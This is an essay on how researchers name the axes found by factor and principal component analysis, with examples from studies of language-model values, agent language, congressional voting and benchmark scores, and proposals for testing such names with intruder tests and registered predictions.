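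Anthropic merged its list of values by hand but left some similar ones separate. The four values that contribute most to the caution end of its first axis are responsible communication, responsibility, responsible guidance and harm reduction. Honesty and intellectual honesty are both among the top four at the candour end, and positivity and positive framing are both among the top four for warmth. With more merging, these axes might have been smaller, or others might have replaced them. A second team could test this by merging the original list without seeing the first team's version and then repeating the analysis.

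### Two sets of names for the same fit

Rotation turns the axes while the data stay where they are. Here is an invented example with four values and two axes, before and after a turn of 45 degrees:

| Value | Axis 1, before | Axis 2, before | Axis 1, after | Axis 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Encouragement | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.85 |
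| Rigour | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.85 |

Rotating the two axes by 45 degrees changes a value's loadings from a and b to (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. Warmth's loadings change from 0.6 and 0.6 to 1.2/1.41 = 0.85 and 0.

The fit is the same before and after the turn. The share of a value's variance that the axes explain is the sum of its squared loadings. For warmth, this is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 before the turn and 0.85² = 0.72 after it. The correlation between two values is the sum of the products of their loadings. For warmth and rigour, this is 0.36 − 0.36 = 0 before the turn and 0 after it.

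Rotating the axes changes the names an analyst would naturally give them. Before rotation, all four values load equally on the first axis, so they might call it "expressiveness" and the second "warmth versus rigour". After rotation, the obvious names are "warmth" and "lack of rigour". A reader who sees "warmth versus rigour" will probably conclude that warmer models are less rigorous, although the two are uncorrelated in this example.

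Rotating the axes doesn't change how well they fit the data, so researchers need a rule for choosing an angle. Zhao and colleagues used varimax, a common rule for finding axes on which each item has either a large loading or almost none. A fixed rule stops analysts from turning the axes until they like the result, but the names still depend on the kind of description the rule favors. For example, "Planful" and "Deliberate" suit the rotated factors for agents' actions but would not have suited the unrotated ones.

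### Tom Swift's metal boxes

Wrong names for the results of an analysis are easiest to spot when the right answer is already known. Armstrong (1967), in *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis*, invented a researcher called Tom Swift, who has to describe 63 solid metal boxes for a metals company. Swift knows some statistics but no geometry or metallurgy. His staff take 11 measurements of each box, but six of them can be calculated from the other five: thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. For example, weight is thickness × width × length × density.

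Swift runs a principal component analysis, keeps every component larger than a single item, and rotates the result. Three components explain 90.7% of the variation. He names each one after the measurements with loadings above 0.7, ignoring the sign:

| Measurements | Swift's name |
|---|---|
| Thickness, volume, surface area, width, weight, edge length | Compactness |
| Density, cost per pound | Intensity |
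| Length, internal diagonal, cross-sectional area | Shortness |

The names sound plausible, but they hide the five simple properties that explain all the measurements. Two of the names also depend on the sign of a component, which is arbitrary. Swift chose "compactness" and "shortness" because the measurements of size happened to have negative loadings. With the signs reversed, he would probably have chosen "bulk" and "length".

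When Swift adds measurements such as hardness, melting point and reflectivity, he finds five components that explain almost 90% of the variation. He gives these components stranger names: impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length.

Armstrong also shows how a good summary can mislead someone who generalizes beyond the data. Volume and surface area correlate at 0.969 in these boxes, so Swift could conclude that they measure the same thing, even though a thin sheet of metal can have the same surface area as a cube and a much smaller volume. Similarly, two values that always appear together in today's models could appear separately in a model trained differently.

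Armstrong made Swift ignorant and chose the silly names for him, so the story shows that this mistake is possible but doesn't show that it is common. Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, blame Swift's technique. They reanalysed a reconstruction of the data with factor analysis instead of principal components, and used parallel analysis to help choose the number of factors. They also used a rotation that lets factors correlate, which matters because Armstrong's rules for generating the boxes made thicker boxes wider and longer on average.

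They found four factors, which they named thickness, width, length, and density/cost per pound. That is much closer to the truth. Density and cost shared a factor, perhaps because gold is both the densest and the most expensive of the nine metals in the data.

Better methods help. But Preacher and MacCallum also relied on which solution was easier to interpret when they chose four factors over five, and they already knew that boxes have a thickness, a width and a length. Researchers who study language models have no known dimensions to check their results against.

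### Agents that say "please"

The factor that Zhao and colleagues call "Responsible" comes from a program that counts words in categories. These are some of its largest loadings:

| Feature of the agent's language | Loading |
|---|---|
| "Clout", a score for confident, high-status wording | 0.92 |
| References to other people | 0.87 |
| Polite words | 0.83 |
| "We" | 0.79 |
| "You" | 0.71 |
| Words expressing certainty | −0.61 |
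| "I" | −0.62 |

None of these features records whether an agent asks before deleting a file or admits that a test failed. Zhao and colleagues explain that a high-scoring model writes as if it were working alongside the reader, so "collegial" would be a better label.

The factor's name changes how the results sound. Scores on this factor fall steeply with release date and correlate at −0.31 with task success. Someone who reads only the label "responsible" would conclude that newer agents are less responsible and that responsible agents fail more often. Calling the factor "collegial" gives the much less alarming finding that newer agents write "we" and "please" less.

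Other evidence also fits the label poorly. Across the 78 models with published scores, "Responsible" correlates at about −0.49 with "Planful", though we might expect a responsible agent to plan its work. Claude Opus 4.7 is more than a standard deviation below average on "Responsible", but in Anthropic's study it leans furthest of three models towards caution, the end of the axis where "responsibility" and "responsible guidance" are among the top values. Both studies could be right, because one measures polite wording and the other measures warnings about risk, but a reader who compared only the names would see a contradiction.

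Zhao and colleagues matched the factor to agreeableness, the human trait of being cooperative and polite, rather than to conscientiousness, so they also seem to interpret it as courtesy. The factor's correlation with models' self-reported agreeableness was −0.20, which is in the wrong direction but not statistically significant. This is weak evidence about the name, because models' self-reports often don't match their behaviour.

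### An old name for new votes

An axis can keep its name after the data no longer support it. For example, NOMINATE's second dimension is linked with civil rights because of votes from the 1940s and 1950s, but that link had mostly disappeared by the late 1970s.

Aldahoul and colleagues still used the old name to interpret language models' positions on votes from 2007 onwards. Even if they had the direction of the axis right, the name would need new evidence, because in recent Congresses the second dimension may partly separate members who follow their party's leaders from those who rebel. A model's position on that dimension might then show only that the model rarely votes like a rebel.

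A researcher could easily check this by testing whether two dimensions predict members' votes on civil rights bills since 2007 much better than one does. If they don't, the researcher should stop using the old name for this period.

### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of models' scores on standard tests. The first component captures about half the variation and gives every test a positive weight, so "general capability" is a natural name. The second captures only about as much variation as the second component of random data would.

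The second component gives positive weights to tests of work with computers, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights to tests of video understanding (−0.35), visual perception (−0.28) and very hard mathematics (−0.26). The author first said it looked like being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision, and perhaps also at maths. A colleague who saw it said, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

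If the colleague had seen only the weights, the name passed a small test, because it correctly predicted which models would score highest. But "OpenAI-ness" with the sign reversed would have passed the same test. The component could also reflect a gap between two developers more than a dimension along which all models vary. Rerunning the analysis without Claude, and then without OpenAI's models, would help distinguish these two possibilities.

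Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, which may have made the component larger. If a Claude model's closest neighbours are often other Claude models, this method makes the family look more alike than it is.

The two names lead to different predictions. "Good at agentic tasks, bad at vision and maths" implies that any developer could build a high-scoring model by specialising in agents. "Claudiness" implies that the next Claude will score highly too, but a name based on a developer stops fitting when the developer's models change. That may already be happening in maths, where Anthropic says an unreleased research version of Claude has since improved a longstanding result related to the Riemann hypothesis.

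The author uses the component as slight evidence that models improve mainly at what their developers work on, since Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents. The name makes this explanation seem obvious, but the author acknowledges that the evidence is only one borderline component.

### Is recognition independent evidence?

Anthropic treats the match between its axes and people's impressions of the models as a sign that the axes track something real. Besides users' comments that Opus 4.7 hedges, it cites its own staff's earlier descriptions of Opus 4.7 as relatively transparent, honest and humble, and of Opus 4.6 as brief. The launch announcement for Sonnet 4.6 had called that model warm, honest and prosocial.

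This is some evidence that the axes are not noise, because noise might easily have made Sonnet the coldest of the three models. But the people who compared the results with the impressions could see both, and many results would have counted as a match. For example, "hedges more" would fit a lean towards caution, candour or depth. The word "honest" in the announcement could have matched the candour end, where honesty is a top value, but Anthropic reports no notable lean towards candour for Sonnet.

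One of the matches seems to conflict with the numbers. Anthropic writes that Opus 4.7 is known for rigour and leans furthest towards it. But the published averages for the other two models imply that Opus 4.7 leans only about 0.07 standard deviations towards rigour, less than the 0.10 for Opus 4.6.

In a stronger test, staff who had not seen the results could read the definitions of the four axes and rank the three models on each. There are six possible orders per axis, so someone guessing at random would get all four right about once in 1,296 attempts. But if the staff had read the same internal descriptions of the models, their rankings would not be independent of one another, so outside users who compared unlabelled replies would be better judges.

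### The case for names

An axis without a name is hard to use. A developer who learns that a new model has moved 0.2 standard deviations along "component 3" can't tell whether to worry. Leaving out the name wouldn't prevent interpretation either, since readers would look at the top items and invent their own names.

A bad name also does less damage than a bad choice of items. It leaves the loadings, the models' positions and the predictions unchanged, so other researchers can replace it without repeating the analysis. A researcher who chooses names before the analysis may look only for familiar traits and miss an unfamiliar one. Most importantly, a name is a hypothesis about what a group of items has in common, and researchers can test it.

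This defence is weaker when the names influence how many axes the researcher keeps. When statistical criteria give different numbers of factors, Preacher and MacCallum recommend comparing how interpretable the solutions are, and interpretability was one of Contreras's reasons for keeping five factors. If researchers drop a sixth axis because they can't name it, the number of dimensions depends partly on their vocabulary.

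Readability and accuracy can also conflict. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, studied topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. They fitted three kinds of model to newspaper and encyclopedia articles and tested each on articles it had not seen. The kind that usually gave the best predictions of the new articles produced the word groups that people found hardest to interpret. If value profiles behave the same way, a researcher who keeps the most readable axes may lose some ability to predict what models do.

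### Intruder tests

Chang and colleagues measured how well the words in a topic model's topics fit together by asking people to spot an intruder. They took a topic's five most probable words and added one that was improbable in that topic but common in another. In the set dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, nearly everyone picks out apple. If the other words have nothing in common, people have to guess. In one topic about politics, seven of eight people chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had ranked it among the topic's most probable words.

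The same test would work for a value axis. The top values at the warmth end of Anthropic's second axis are positive framing, warmth, positivity and encouragement, and most people would notice if someone added "optimisation". The brevity end of the third axis might do worse. Its top values are brevity, respect for preferences, compliance and accommodation. If someone added "nuance", many people might choose "brevity" as the intruder, because the other three original values are about doing what the user wants. "Compliance" would then be a better name for this end.

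An intruder test of this kind shows whether the items in a group belong together, but it doesn't test the group's name, which can be misleading even when the items do belong together.

### Testing the label itself

Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021), in *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*, developed tests for topic labels. They reviewed 20 articles in leading political science journals that used topic models. Nearly all listed each topic's top words, and more than half gave no other evidence of what the topics meant. Only five reported a check designed for their own topics.

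A topic's top words can leave out much of what it covers. In Ying and colleagues' data, one topic's top words include health, care, affordable and medicaid, but after reading the documents they labelled it "Healthcare/Reproductive Rights". If a study found that women in Congress discuss this topic more, its conclusion would depend heavily on which half of the label it used.

Their procedure begins with independent labelling. They fitted 100 topics to more than 160,000 Facebook posts by US senators, and each member of the team labelled every topic after reading its top words and 50 typical posts. They kept 20 topics on which their labels agreed best. For comparison, research assistants labelled the same topics from the top words alone. The assistants wrote "Economy" where the team had written "Student Loan/Debt", and "Prescription Medicine" where the team had written "Drug Abuse".

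Paid online workers then tested both sets of labels in two ways. In one test, they read a post and chose the best of four labels. In the other, they picked out the one label of four that didn't belong to the post's top topics. Guessing would be right 25% of the time in either. The table shows how often workers were right about posts on domestic policy.

| Test | Wrong or intruding labels | Careful labels | Cursory labels |
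|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best label | Other domestic topics | 78.8% | 71.7% |
| Choose the best label | Foreign or military topics | 96.4% | 91.8% |
| Find the intruder | Another domestic topic | 70.3% | 49.0% |
| Find the intruder | A foreign or military topic | 92.8% | 93.9% |

When the intruder was about a completely different subject, the cursory labels did as well as the careful ones. They did worse only when the alternatives were similar. For value axes, asking people whether a reply is "warm" or "rigorous" is therefore too easy. They should have to choose between similar labels, such as "deference" and "brevity", which share two of their top values in Anthropic's study.

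To test the name "Responsible", researchers could show people pairs of agents' messages, one from a run that scored high on the factor and one from a run that scored low. They could ask some people to pick the more responsible agent and others to pick the more courteous one. If the second group's choices matched the factor scores much more often, "courteous" would be the better name.

These tests are cheap, and Ying and colleagues paid between $20 and $60 for 500 answers. But there is no agreed passing score, and 70% could be good for difficult texts but poor for easy ones. The team also tested the 20 topics it found easiest to label consistently, so the other 80 might have done worse. Ying and colleagues recommend using the tests in addition to checks based on theory, such as whether senators write more about subjects that their committees handle.

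### Predicting new items from the name

A label that describes known items well might still fail on new ones. To test this, a researcher can give people the axis's name and a short definition, without the loadings, and ask them to predict which new items will load positively and which negatively. The researcher then measures those items in the same models and compares the results with the predictions.

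People who see only the name "responsible" might predict that high-scoring agents ask before deleting files and report their own mistakes, while people who see only "courteous" might predict more greetings and apologies. If predictions from a name are right about the sign of 15 out of 20 loadings, random guessing would do as well only about 2% of the time, assuming the items are independent. The most informative items are those for which rival names lead to different predictions. People given either name would expect high-scoring agents to say "thank you", so finding that they do doesn't show which name fits better.

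Researchers can test a name on new models as well as on new items. Before a developer releases a model, a researcher could use each of the rival names for Epoch AI's second component to predict the model's score on that component. A non-Anthropic model that is excellent at agentic tasks but weak at vision would be an especially good test of the name "Claudiness".

Researchers can make these predictions more convincing by registering them, which means publishing a dated plan before they see the new data. The plan should include the names, the items that belong to each, and the results that would make the researchers abandon a name. Armstrong similarly proposed that analysts write down beforehand how many factors they expected, what kinds, and which combinations of items would be unreasonable. They could then judge the result by something other than how sensible it looked afterwards.

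Researchers can't register a name for an axis that nobody has thought of yet, but they can explore half the data, register the names they choose, and test them on the other half. The two halves should contain different models. Registration also doesn't correct a biased name. If Zhao and colleagues had registered "Responsible" and its list of polite words in advance, the same factor might have appeared, and the name would still have been misleading. The registered plan has to include predictions that could show the name to be wrong.

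### Asking a language model for the name

Some researchers have a language model choose the names. In ValueLex, for example, Biedma and colleagues had GPT-4 name the groups of values. This looks more objective because the model isn't trying to defend a theory or reach a particular result. It can also name the groups without being told which of the models being tested scored high.

Even when a language model names the axes and clusters, the researchers still choose the model, write the prompt, and decide how many items and examples to include. The model has also learned from human writing, including a great deal of psychology. Given a list of polite and cooperative behaviours, it may suggest "agreeableness" because the term is familiar, even if the behaviours go together for a different reason in language models. The name then depends less on the researchers' expectations and more on those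 in the model's training data.

Asking several language models to name the axes and clusters doesn't remove the bias, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If five models all suggest "integrity", they may have learned the same associations from similar text. It is also a problem when a model names the values of its own family, because its training may have given it a particular idea of what words like "helpful" or "honest" mean. Contreras's comparison of model judges with human raters hints at this problem.

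People who know too little about the data can also introduce bias. Ying and colleagues let online workers choose labels from a list and found that the workers could miss basic facts about a topic. They tended to prefer a specific label that suited the post in front of them, even when the topic was much broader.

Language models are more useful for suggesting several rival names than for choosing one. A researcher can ask for ten names, shuffle the items and ask again, then reverse the signs of the loadings to see whether the model gives the opposite name. If "compactness" becomes "bulk", the name has passed this test, but if it becomes "impressiveness", the items probably don't determine a clear name. People who haven't seen the loadings can then test the remaining names on new replies.
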